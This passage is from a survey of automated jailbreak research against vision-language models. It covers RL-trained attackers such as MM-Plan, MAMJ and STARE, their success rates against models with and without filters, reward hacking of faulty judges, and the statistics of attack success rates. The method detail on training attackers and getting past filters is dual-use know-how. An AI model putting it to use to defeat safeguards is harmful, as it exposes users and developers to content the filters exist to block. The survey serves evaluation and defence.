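The planner's training carried over to other goals and targets. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded on 48.1% of examples whose questions had appeared in training with a different image and 45.3% of those with new questions. A planner trained only against Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 29.7% of examples against Claude Sonnet 4.5, three times the rate of an untrained planner. A developer with no budget for attacking a commercial model could therefore start with an open one, although training against Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself added another 17 percentage points.

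Removing cropping, covering and blurring also lowered the rate, by 18 points on Qwen3-VL-8B and 27 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In MM-Plan's main results, the program also writes the final request inside a picture, as FigStep does. Leaving that out lowered the rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 46.3% to 41.3%, so the 46.3% reflects both harm that depends on the image and the older method of hiding text in a picture.

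The researchers used Llama Guard 3 Vision to screen the attacker's messages and images before they reached Qwen3-VL-8B. It cut the success rate of direct requests from 11.9% to 0.3%, but reduced MM-Plan's only from 54.4% to 49.4%. The filter didn't examine the target's answers, where the harmful content would appear.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged all the answers, including its own. On a sample of 400 conversations, it agreed with human reviewers 88.5% of the time on whether an answer could be used for harm. The researchers also tried GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as planners, but GPT-5 refused all 320 requests to plan an attack, and Claude refused nearly all of them. Attackers like this have to use open models, or models whose owners have removed the refusals.

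### MAMJ: instructions first, then weights

MM-Plan changes the attacker's weights but keeps its instructions the same. Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, improve both. Their system, MAMJ, uses the open model Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking as the attacker. For each goal, the attacker writes a text message and an image description, which the image generator Z-Image turns into a picture. During training, GPT-4o was the target and also scored its own answers from 1 to 5.

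MAMJ first improves the strategy prompt, the attacker's general instructions for constructing an attack. It runs the current prompt on three goals. A second model, the critic, examines each failed attack separately and notes why it failed and what to change. The critic then uses all these notes and the current prompt to write one new version. The program tests the new version on the same three goals and keeps it only if it succeeds on more of them than the current prompt did.

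When three attacks fail with equal rewards, GRPO has no training signal, but the critic's written feedback can still distinguish an outright refusal from an answer that missed the point.

MAMJ tests each surviving prompt on 26 further goals, two from each category of harm, and adds it to an archive. It then chooses which archived prompt to revise next, favoring each in proportion to the number of goals on which it has the best result so far. If prompt A succeeds on three of four goals and prompt B succeeds only on the fourth, MAMJ picks A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. It can therefore still build on whatever makes B work where A fails, whereas a search that followed the best average would drop B. At the end, MAMJ keeps the prompt with the best average.

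The program uses only three goals to decide whether a new prompt is better, so luck must affect many of these decisions. Cui and colleagues found that results varied noticeably between runs, so they ran the whole search seven times and kept the best prompt. In the run they describe in detail, the program tried 13 revisions and accepted two.

The second stage keeps that prompt fixed and trains the weights with GRPO. Each update uses 32 goals from a training set of 1,072, with four attacks per goal, or 7,680 attacks over 60 updates. The reward is the judge's score rescaled to a range of 0 to 1, or 0 if the attacker's output lacks a required part. The training covers the attacker's private reasoning as well as the attack it writes. When the researchers left the reasoning out of the update, the final success rate was 9 points lower and training became unstable.

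### MAMJ's results

Cui and colleagues tested MAMJ on the 1,680 MM-SafetyBench questions, against GPT-4o and two models it had not trained on (Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and ByteDance's Seed 2.0). They gave IDEATOR and VisCo the same attacker model and image generator as MAMJ.

| Attack success rate (%) | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Seed 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisCo, four rounds | 54.2 | 48.0 | 55.8 |
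| IDEATOR, three rounds | 61.9 | 56.7 | 62.9 |
| MAMJ, two rounds | 82.0 | 79.3 | 83.0 |

The abstract gives slightly lower rates for MAMJ (81.0%, 78.9% and 82.3%) and a lead of up to 24.1 points over the best earlier method, while the largest lead in the results is 22.6 points. The paper's FigStep results for GPT-4o and Gemini are identical in all 13 categories, almost certainly because of a copying error, so they can't be used for comparison.

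IDEATOR had only one three-round line of attack in this test, instead of its usual seven. MAMJ's lead might be much smaller if IDEATOR had all seven.

MAMJ's lead over IDEATOR on GPT-4o also varied with the kind of goal. MAMJ succeeded on 339 more questions, but 179 of those were in four categories: legal opinions, financial advice, health advice and government decisions. In the other nine categories together, MAMJ's success rate was 88% and IDEATOR's was 74%. For illegal activity, IDEATOR did slightly better, with 89.7% against 87.6%. A score of 4 was enough to count as a success, and the judge's instructions allow that score for an answer that contains prohibited content without directly fulfilling the request.

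Training on one target helped against others, since the success rates against Gemini and Seed were within 3 points of the rate against GPT-4o. Without further training, MAMJ also succeeded on 87.8% of 500 SafeBench goals against GPT-4o. IDEATOR reached 79.0%, so MAMJ led by 8.8 points, less than half its lead on MM-SafetyBench. MAMJ probably had an extra advantage on MM-SafetyBench because its training goals followed the same recipe as that benchmark's questions, although the researchers removed near-duplicates.

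To find out how much each stage contributed, the researchers ran them separately against GPT-4o.

| Version | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained attacker, general instructions | 35.4 |
| Improved strategy prompt only | 68.7 |
| GRPO only | 63.2 |
| Both | 82.0 |

The improved prompt alone added 33 points, more than GRPO did on its own, and used about one-seventh as much computation by the researchers' estimate. GRPO then added another 13 points. GRPO may have done worse alone because it can only reinforce attacks that the model already writes, whereas instructions can change the attacker's whole approach at once. Cui and colleagues suggest instead that successes were too rare under the general instructions. That explanation is more doubtful, because at a success rate of 35% only about a fifth of groups would have equal results if all goals were equally hard, and the graded reward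 would separate attempts in some of those groups.

Comparing each attack with others on the same goal was important. When the program used a single running average of all rewards instead, the final rate was 72.4%, only 4 points above the improved prompt alone. Standardising the rewards across all 32 goals gave 76.8%.

MAMJ was less effective against protected versions of GPT-4o. Two of the four defences give the target extra safety instructions, and the other two use a separate model to screen the exchange.

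| Attack success rate (%) | IDEATOR | MAMJ |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.9 | 82.0 |
| AdaShield (instructions) | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| VLMGuard-R1 (instructions) | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (filter) | 41.1 | 54.2 |
| LlavaGuard (filter) | 49.6 | 64.2 |

Each defence lowered MAMJ's rate by 18 to 33 points, and the added instructions removed most of its lead over IDEATOR. The researchers did not retrain MAMJ against the defended systems, so an attacker trained on them might do better. They also don't report how many harmless requests the defences blocked.

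GPT-4o was the training target, the training judge and the final judge, so MAMJ could have learned attacks that GPT-4o in particular would score as successful. Cui and colleagues therefore rescored the same answers with Seed 2.0. MAMJ's rate barely changed, from 82.0% to 81.1%, and IDEATOR's went from 61.9% to 61.3%. Red-TTT had lost much more of its lead when a different judge graded its results. But Seed 2.0 used the same instructions and threshold as GPT-4o, so this test can't show whether those are too lenient.

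Generating the images took about 97% of the estimated computation. MAMJ uses fewer images per goal than IDEATOR, but by the researchers' figures it takes about 8,900 attacks for this saving to make up for the computation used in training. A single test on a few hundred goals would take much less computation with IDEATOR.

### Training the image generator

MAMJ learns to write better image descriptions, but the image generator stays the same. Cui and colleagues saw little reason to train the generator, because most of the failures they examined were due to refusals rather than badly drawn pictures. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did train the image generator in *STARE*, though for a different task.

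In their toxic continuation test, the target receives a picture and the start of a sentence, which it has to continue. An attack succeeds if Detoxify, a classifier for offensive language, gives the continuation a score above 0.5 for at least one of six kinds of toxicity. Like MIRAGE's toxicity scores, this measures offensive language, not practical harm.

STARE trains a prompt editor and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium together. For each sentence, the editor writes four altered versions, and the generator draws eight pictures for each version. GRPO trains the editor by comparing the average results of the four versions, and the generator by comparing all 32 individual results. The reward adds the toxicity of the continuation to a measure of how well the picture matches the prompt, which favours recognisable pictures.

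A generator of this kind starts with random noise and turns it into a picture in small steps. STARE treats each step as a decision that training can make more or less likely. It adds randomness to the steps so that the eight pictures differ enough to compare.

STARE succeeded on 31.4% of 1,000 test prompts against LLaVA-1.6, compared with 5.2% for the text alone. The abstract reports a 68% improvement over earlier methods, but the comparison is with ART, which reached 18.6% and can't change the generator's weights. An older reinforcement learning method that can change them, like STARE, reached 27.8%. STARE's 31.4% was the best of three settings, and the other two beat the older method by only about 1 percentage point.

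Training the generator contributed to the success rate, which was 25.6% with generator training alone and 22.0% with prompt editing alone. The finished attacks also worked to some extent on other models, succeeding 16.0% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13.6% on GPT-5.4, compared with 5.6% and 4.8% for ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures.

Mao and colleagues then examined when harmful content appeared during image generation. Disabling the early steps reduced threats and identity attacks by about 60% but insults by only 2%. Disabling the late steps reduced insults and obscenity by about a third and barely changed threats and identity attacks. These results could help developers of image generators decide when to check a picture, but they are less useful to developers of vision-language models, who see only the finished image.

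STARE used Detoxify scores as both its training reward and its main test result. Some of its improvement may therefore come from wording that Detoxify scores too highly, especially since STARE's lead over the older method was small.

### Attackers that satisfy a faulty scorer

GRPO reinforces any attack that gets an above-average reward, even if the judge scored it wrongly. If four attacks all fail but the judge wrongly counts one as a success, that attack gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a real success would. A mistake like this in a final test makes one number wrong, but during training it can teach the attacker to write more attacks that trigger the same mistake.

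Researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia describe two such errors in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. They train a text attacker against the guardrails of financial applications. Each round uses 12 attacks for each of four goals. In one task, the attacker must write a message that contains a given piece of personal data without a detector noticing it. If the attacker leaves the data out, the detector correctly finds nothing, and a scorer that doesn't check whether the data is present would record a win.

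The bank's reward is therefore zero unless the data is present. Checking this is difficult because a valid attack may disguise the data with unusual characters. The researchers compared several checkers on 800 examples. A language model they had used earlier wrongly detected the data in 13.5% of the examples where it was missing, compared with 2.5% for the best checker.

The other error came from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which sometimes counted an attack as successful because the target had done something wrong that was unrelated to the attack's goal. For example, a reply that reveals an email address hasn't fulfilled a request for something else. One of the researchers confirmed 274 such false successes by hand. A second model, Jev, rejected 223 of them, or 81%. In a broader test, it also rejected about a third of everything Opus had counted as a success, so part of that 81% comes from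 Jev being stricter in general.

The 274 cases came from a search for suspicious explanations in the judge's records, so they don't show how common the error is. The researchers also note that a judge's mistake doesn't prove the attacker learned to exploit it. They tested the judges only on saved conversations and don't yet know whether a better judge would produce a better attacker.

A mathematics experiment in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gives some idea of when models begin to exploit a flawed judge. The researchers trained models with GRPO, using flawed judges as the only reward. One judge was designed to accept any answer that left out the usual box around the final result. One model already left out the box occasionally, and it began exploiting the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model left out the box only 5 times in 76,800 attempts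 and never learned to exploit the flaw. An attacker is therefore most likely to learn to exploit errors that it already triggers fairly often.

In red teaming, a trained attacker can raise its score without carrying out a real attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes one that did this by getting the target to echo text.

Guo and colleagues suggest using several reward models or having people check some of the results during training. Simpler precautions also help. The bank's program gives no reward for an empty reply or an unreadable score, and leaves both out of the update, so a broken connection can't look like a successful attack. A second judge at the end, as in the MAMJ test, can catch an attacker that has learned one model's peculiarities. It won't catch an error that both judges make, such as giving credit for the wrong goal, unless they are instructed to look for it.

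## What attack success rates do and do not measure

Cui and colleagues checked MAMJ's scores with a second judge, which can expose scoring errors but can't make two success rates comparable if they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons are invalid for this reason and that judges' errors invalidate others. Several later papers report new experiments that support their argument. Other papers have found that changing the judge hardly changes the ranking of models, so it is still unclear how much we can conclude from a success rate.

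### What the number estimates

An ASR of 65% describes the result of one test, but readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether one attack is stronger or one model is safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues compare ASRs to survival rates in a drug trial, which matter mainly as estimates of survival among everyone who might take the drug.

Three choices in a jailbreak test determine what the attack success rate (ASR) estimates. The success criteria define which answers count as harmful. The distribution of goals defines which requests the test represents, and in what proportions. The conditions include the attacker's access, the target's settings and the number of tries. The estimate relies on a judge that only approximates the success criteria and a list of goals that is only a sample from the distribution.

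Two attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. The measurements must also be valid, meaning that each test estimates its quantity accurately. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it had.

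A 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG against a Llama 2 model. The new method varied the target's sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. It collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. GCG got one answer per goal, after 500 steps of optimisation. The 89% is therefore roughly the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, while the 31% is the chance of success in a single attempt.

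Chouldechova and colleagues also object to some of the requests that researchers test models with. One collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of its ten requests about political activities, they found only one where an answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers such questions gets a high ASR without doing anything wrong. SafeBench's questions about legal, financial and health advice cause the same problem in tests of image attacks.

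### How extra tries raise the rate

If every try at a goal has the same chance *p* of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

A 10% chance per try becomes 41% after 5 tries and 99.5% after 50, although no single try has become more effective.

The average chance of success per try isn't enough to predict the ASR after several tries, because the chance differs between goals. Suppose half the goals have a 20% chance per try and the other half have none. The average is 10%, but the ASR is 34% after 5 tries and can never pass 50%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success as unknown and varying from goal to goal.

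Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of the 2023 method's success came from the number of tries. They sent 100 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 answers per request under each setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. At high temperatures, some requests became less likely to succeed, but more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

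A published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods gave each method about 50 tries per goal but gave the unaltered requests only one. A later test gave the unaltered requests 50 tries at a temperature of 2.0, and they succeeded 83% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the original comparison, the best method had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

The 83% is probably too high. It comes from the classifier that Yangsibo Huang and colleagues released in 2023. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that this classifier overcounts successes when requests are repeated. They sent 50 unaltered requests to the same Llama 2 model 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. The classifier counted 80% of the requests as successes, a stricter judge counted 50%, and one researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. None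 of the 50 had succeeded on a single try in their main test, though. If the lowest estimate is right, about 21 of the requests eventually got a harmful answer without any attack.

A jailbreak that gets 50 tries per goal should have to succeed more often than the plain request does when it also gets 50 tries. Few of the image attacks have been tested this way. Unequal budgets also affect comparisons between attacks, such as the one between TreeTeaming and Trust-VLM.

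*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as a success only if all *k* tries succeed. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 3% chance of succeeding on all five. The first figure matters to an attacker who needs one harmful answer, while the second is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether an attack works reliably.

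### Choosing the best settings

Attacks also have their own settings, and papers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR with each of its three sets of attacker instructions and with one, two or three rounds of revision. Against the small open model Mistral-7B, the best of the nine combinations succeeded on 69% of 100 goals, while the average was 39.7%. With three rounds, at least one of the three sets of instructions worked on 88% of goals.

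They propose reporting two extra numbers. One measures how far the best result exceeds the average:

$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}} = \frac{69 - 39.7}{69} \approx 0.42$$

The other, union coverage, is the share of goals on which at least one combination succeeded. For an attack that encodes requests in a made-up alphabet, the best of 36 combinations reached 81% on the same model, the average combination reached 16%, and union coverage was 100%.

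Both numbers have weaknesses. Researchers can change the average by including more or fewer bad settings. Union coverage gives the attacker more tries, since three sets of instructions with three rounds each allow nine prompts instead of three. Maple and colleagues didn't run the best instructions three times for comparison, so the increase from 69% to 88% may come partly from repetition. Still, a developer who fixed only the failures counted in the 69% would have missed goals that the same attack could reach with other instructions.

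### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can miss harmful answers or wrongly flag harmless ones. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. For one try per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

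In one of their examples, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. Yet the first model gets an ASR of 46% and the second 60%. The judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Its overall accuracy is the same for both because it misses more of the first model's harmful answers but wrongly flags more of the second model's harmless ones.

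The choice of judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a fixed rule. When ChatGPT judged the attack, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

False alarms add up over repeated tries just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will still be scored as succeeding on 64% of goals after 20 tries per goal. The table compares this attack with the two working attacks from the earlier example, which are assumed to be scored by a perfect judge.

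| Reported ASR (%) | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance on every goal | 10 | 41 | 88 | 99.5 |
| 20% chance on half the goals, none on the rest | 10 | 34 | 49 | 50 |
| No real successes, 5% false alarms | 5 | 23 | 64 | 92 |

By 20 tries, the useless attack looks better than one that works on half the goals. In practice, the judge's errors are rarely independent. A target may give nearly the same harmless answer 20 times, and a judge that scores the first one correctly will probably score the others correctly too. The number of goals wrongly counted as successes then grows more slowly, but a low error rate on single answers doesn't guarantee a low error rate on goals.

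### Why search finds the judge's mistakes

Most automated attacks in this field keep the attempts that score high and build on them. A score can be high because the answer is harmful or because the judge is wrong, and the search cannot separate the two cases.

Judging errors distort results most when the target is hard to attack. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 500 of 1,000 attempts succeed, it flags 450 real successes and 25 false ones, so 95% of its flags are right. If only 10 succeed, it flags 9 real successes and about 50 false ones, so only 15% of its flags are right. Against such a target, a program that stops at the first flagged answer will usually stop at a false success. Training on these scores makes the problem worse, as the reward errors in the Commonwealth Bank's system suggested.

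*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect in text attacks. People read 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and the paper multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that were actually harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N sampling fell from the highest success rate to the lowest after this correction. It had made thousands of attempts to get some of its flagged answers.

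The researchers also gave the answers to four other judges, whose accuracy was close to chance when half the answers were harmful. This result doesn't show how accurate judges are in general, because every answer had already been flagged once, so the sample left out the easy refusals that judges nearly always score correctly. The correction removes false successes but can't restore harmful answers that the first judge missed.

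A vote among judges didn't solve the problem, because for several goals the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each goal before counting a success. A simpler precaution is to have a person read the answer that ended the search.

### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge matters in an ordinary benchmark. They ran eight text attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests per model, and scored the results in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second is the 2023 classifier, and the third is a Qwen3 model that follows the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a 2024 scoring method.

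StrongREJECT was a response to jailbreaks that get an answer but not a useful one. The judge first decides whether the target refused (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) the answer is, from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal always scores 0, and an answer with no specific help counts as a refusal even if it sounds cooperative. An answer rated 3 for being specific and 4 for being convincing scores 5/8, or 0.625, which passes this study's threshold of 0.5.

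The table shows average success rates over the three models for five of the attacks and for the unaltered requests.

| Attack success rate (%) | Keyword matching | 2023 classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
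| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

The low-resource-language attack translates a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Hmong, and translates the answer back. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under StrongREJECT's instructions, where it did worse than no attack. The researchers read the 50 answers from Vicuna that a scoring model had picked, and in 31 of them Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these answers as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they give no help.

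The other two judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, while the StrongREJECT instructions produced a success rate of 37.3%. There are also reasons to doubt the third judge, Qwen3. The same model wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, and it gave all 50 of that attack's results against Vicuna a perfect score. Nobody systematically checked its ratings against human labels. The study shows that the judges disagree, and the translated requests show that keyword matching was badly wrong, but it doesn't establish which attack was best.

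The ranking of two attacks on Vicuna also reversed when the number of tries changed. An attack that rewords the request succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 tries, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one try. When both had at most five tries, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewording attack on 16%. The researchers also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole change.

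### Checking judges against people

Papers often check their own judge on their own data. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that this makes judges hard to compare. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* provides one of the few careful checks of judges on image attacks. The attack puts a request into the last panel of a three-panel comic and asks the target model to complete the story. Eight trained annotators labelled 2,869 answers from 20 models. Two people read each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

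The human annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.751, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This figure does not measure the accuracy of the judges, which the researchers tested separately using harmful and harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects.

| Error rate (%) | False alarms, harmful requests | Misses, harmful requests | False alarms, harmless requests | Misses, harmless requests |
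|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 8.9 | 16.5 | 43.7 | 33.3 |
| StrongREJECT | 13.0 | 24.6 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| BeaverDam-7B | 10.8 | 18.9 | 8.9 | 51.1 |
| Majority of the three | 10.0 | 18.3 | 23.4 | 42.2 |

The majority vote did slightly worse than the HarmBench classifier alone on harmful requests. All the judges had trouble with harmless requests, where people found 45 harmful answers among 1,435 and the judges' majority vote flagged 352. The error rates imply that only about 26 of those 352 were really harmful. The vocabulary of a sensitive subject alone seems to have triggered many of the false alarms. These answers came from only ten harmless requests, so the rates could be quite different for other subjects.

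The error rates can't be used to correct the study's success rates, because they vary between models and attacks. If the majority vote missed 18.3% of harmful answers from every model and attack, no single attack could be expected to score above 81.7%. But a text attack scored 95.5% on Gemma 3 27B, so the judges must have missed a smaller share of harmful answers there than average. Chouldechova and colleagues had warned that errors vary between targets and attacks, and they recommend reporting judge accuracy separately for each.

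Judging errors also vary by subject. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its three-judge system on 600 human-labelled answers and found 89.0% agreement. False alarms were rare, but the system missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall, with a miss rate of 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. A model equally easy to jailbreak on both subjects would therefore look about a third more vulnerable on cybersecurity.

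For image attacks, a judge also has to recognise answers that misread the input, as the scale that Azulay and colleagues used does. *MMJailBench* (2026) leaves those answers out of a second success rate:

$$\text{CASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N - N_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

If 30 of 100 attacks succeed and the target model misreads 40 others, the ordinary attack success rate is 30%, while the conditional rate, which excludes the misread attacks, is 50%. The conditional rate better measures how often the model answers a request it has understood.

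### Answers that look harmful but are wrong

A judge can follow its instructions perfectly and still count an answer that would be useless to a criminal as a successful jailbreak. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 model answers that looked helpful but contained deliberately incorrect information. A judge using StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks. An ordinary language-model judge counted 57.8%, and giving it web search barely helped.

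Their own method, SEAV, splits an answer into steps and checks each one against web sources. It then works out which steps depend on others and whether the answer has them in a possible order. Finally, a language model uses these results to rate how well someone could carry out the instructions. SEAV counted 42.2% of the deliberately wrong answers as successes, the lowest rate of the methods compared. That is still a lot of mistakes if all the answers were wrong, but the researchers didn't check them individually, so some may have been more accurate than intended.

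When applied to answers with several ordered steps that four public collections had labelled as successful jailbreaks, SEAV rejected 51.0% in one collection, 34.7% in another, 22.1% in a third and none in the fourth. The samples had only 49 to 77 answers each, and nobody independently checked whether SEAV or the original label was right. On 262 answers with human labels, SEAV matched the human labels 91.6% of the time and StrongREJECT 92.0%, so SEAV's extra checking did not improve agreement with them.

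SEAV's rate on the deliberately wrong answers fell from 42.2% to 18.2% when GLM-5 replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and the search tool was also changed, although Wu and colleagues describe SEAV as stable across the judge models they tested. SEAV is also expensive, at about $200 per 1,000 answers. It can pass an answer whose steps are correct but too vague to follow.

Whether a wrong answer should count as a successful attack depends on the purpose of the test. To estimate how much an attack would help a criminal, researchers need to know whether the instructions work. For a developer testing refusal training, the answer is a failure even if the instructions don't work, because the model tried to help. Wu and colleagues accept that for some requests, such as those for child sexual abuse material or mass-casualty weapons, any answer other than a refusal should count as a failure. MIRAGE's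 toxicity filter, which checks for offensive language, doesn't suit either purpose well.

### What the rates can still establish

None of these objections affects an individual verified success. If a person reads the answer and confirms that it is harmful, the weakness exists whatever the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt such red teaming from their criticism. For a developer looking for things to fix, the list of confirmed attacks may be more useful than the rate.

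A failed attack is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a successful attack is that it's vulnerable. If an attack has a 5% chance of success per try, all 50 of 50 independent tries will still fail about 8% of the time. A low success rate for one attacker is also weak evidence that a better attacker would fail.

Defenders of the usual practice also argue that the best-case rate is the right one to report, because real attackers will use the best settings they can find. Maple and colleagues call this the strongest objection to their proposal and agree that the best case should stay in the report. They reply that an attacker can also combine settings, so even the best single rate can understate the danger. Developers can reasonably use a best-case rate for planning if it is reported with the number of tries, but it is a poor basis for deciding which of two attacks is better.

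The most useful comparisons are matched tests, in which every model faces the same goals, attacks, budget and judge. Suppose the judge's error rates are the same for two models. Then the expected gap between their reported rates, with one try per goal, is

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$$

The judge's errors shrink the measured gap between two success rates, but the order stays the same as long as the judge flags a larger share of harmful answers than of harmless ones. With the majority vote's error rates on harmful requests in the comic study, a real gap of 20 points would be measured as about 14 points.

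Some evidence suggests that model rankings stay similar when the judge, benchmark or scoring method changes. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that both read and create images, three judge models and human annotators rated the same kinds of output and ranked the tested models in the same order. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 language models under many combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one model in the middle moved across nine positions.

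In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart for two of the models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used the same panel of five judges for every target and required four of them to agree. It claims that using the same panel keeps the gaps between models intact. But the panel preserves the models' order only if the judges make the same errors on every model, and even then the gaps can shrink. The study also rechecks the order for every possible number of required votes, which is a sensible test but wouldn't catch an error that most of the judges share.

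The disagreement is therefore about how much judge errors differ between models. In some cases they seem to differ little. The *AI Security Leaderboard* system missed 24.7% of real jailbreaks from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% from Grok 4.3, too small a difference to reverse a clear ranking. In the Claude Haiku example, at least one of the two judges must have been very inaccurate. A 40-point difference in a matched test is probably real, but nobody can rely on a 5-point difference without human labels for both models.

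### What a test report has to state

Chouldechova, Nguyen and Maple, each with colleagues, publish recommendations that overlap a good deal. For an image-and-text test, a reader needs at least the following.

- The exact target, including the model version, its sampling settings, and whether the product's filters were on.
- The goals, where they came from, and which policy makes each one harmful.
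- What counts as a success, and whether the rate is a share of goals or of attempts.
- The query budget per goal, the number of turns and fresh starts allowed, and the rule for stopping. Calls to the attacker, the judge and the image generator belong in a separate count.
- The success rate of the unaltered request with the same number of tries, and of a matching text-only attack.
- The judge's version, instructions and threshold, and whether the same judge guided the search.
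- The judge's misses and false alarms against human labels, for each target and attack, along with the share of answers that misread the image.
- Results for several budgets and from repeated runs of the whole search.

Some of this takes little extra work because the program already has the data. Maple and colleagues point out that a researcher who reports the best of nine settings has already run the other eight. Human labeling costs the most. Reading only the flagged answers reduces that cost, but researchers also need to read a random sample of the rest to find out what the judge missed.

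A usable result might read like this, with invented numbers. Attack A succeeded on 62 of 200 goals against model M without filters, using at most 20 queries per goal. Sending the unaltered request 20 times succeeded on 14 of the 200 goals. People read all 62 successful answers and confirmed 55 of them. They also read a random sample of 200 answers the judge had marked harmless and found no harmful ones. The confirmed rate is 27.5%, but with only 200 goals, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 34% because of chance alone. A score of 30% for another attack in the same test would not be enough to show that it is better.

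## Testing and hardening deployed models, 2025 to 2026

A filter may block an attack that works on the model alone, so developers have to attack the whole system to find out whether a product is safe.

### The model, the interface and the product

Developers use a commercial model through a programming interface, or API, while most other people use an app such as ChatGPT. Both can have filters, but the filters may differ. OpenAI's image models, for example, let API customers choose between two levels of moderation. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the lower level as much more permissive than the default.

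Companies also monitor accounts. OpenAI lists offline detection and "threat disruption" as a layer of protection alongside refusals and classifiers. Banning an account limits how many times an attacker can try. If each try has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who loses the account after 20 tries has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 99% for an attacker who gets 500 tries. An attacker who can easily open new accounts can get around this limit.

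A model's answers can also depend on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk, and to apply that caution to a wider range of their dual-use requests. A researcher's new account may therefore get answers that a suspected attacker's account would not.

The image-and-text attackers in the earlier sections send large numbers of automated queries, which in practice means using an API. Their success rates on closed models therefore measure the model and any API filters together, not the consumer app. The rates are also little evidence of whether account monitoring would have stopped a real attacker.

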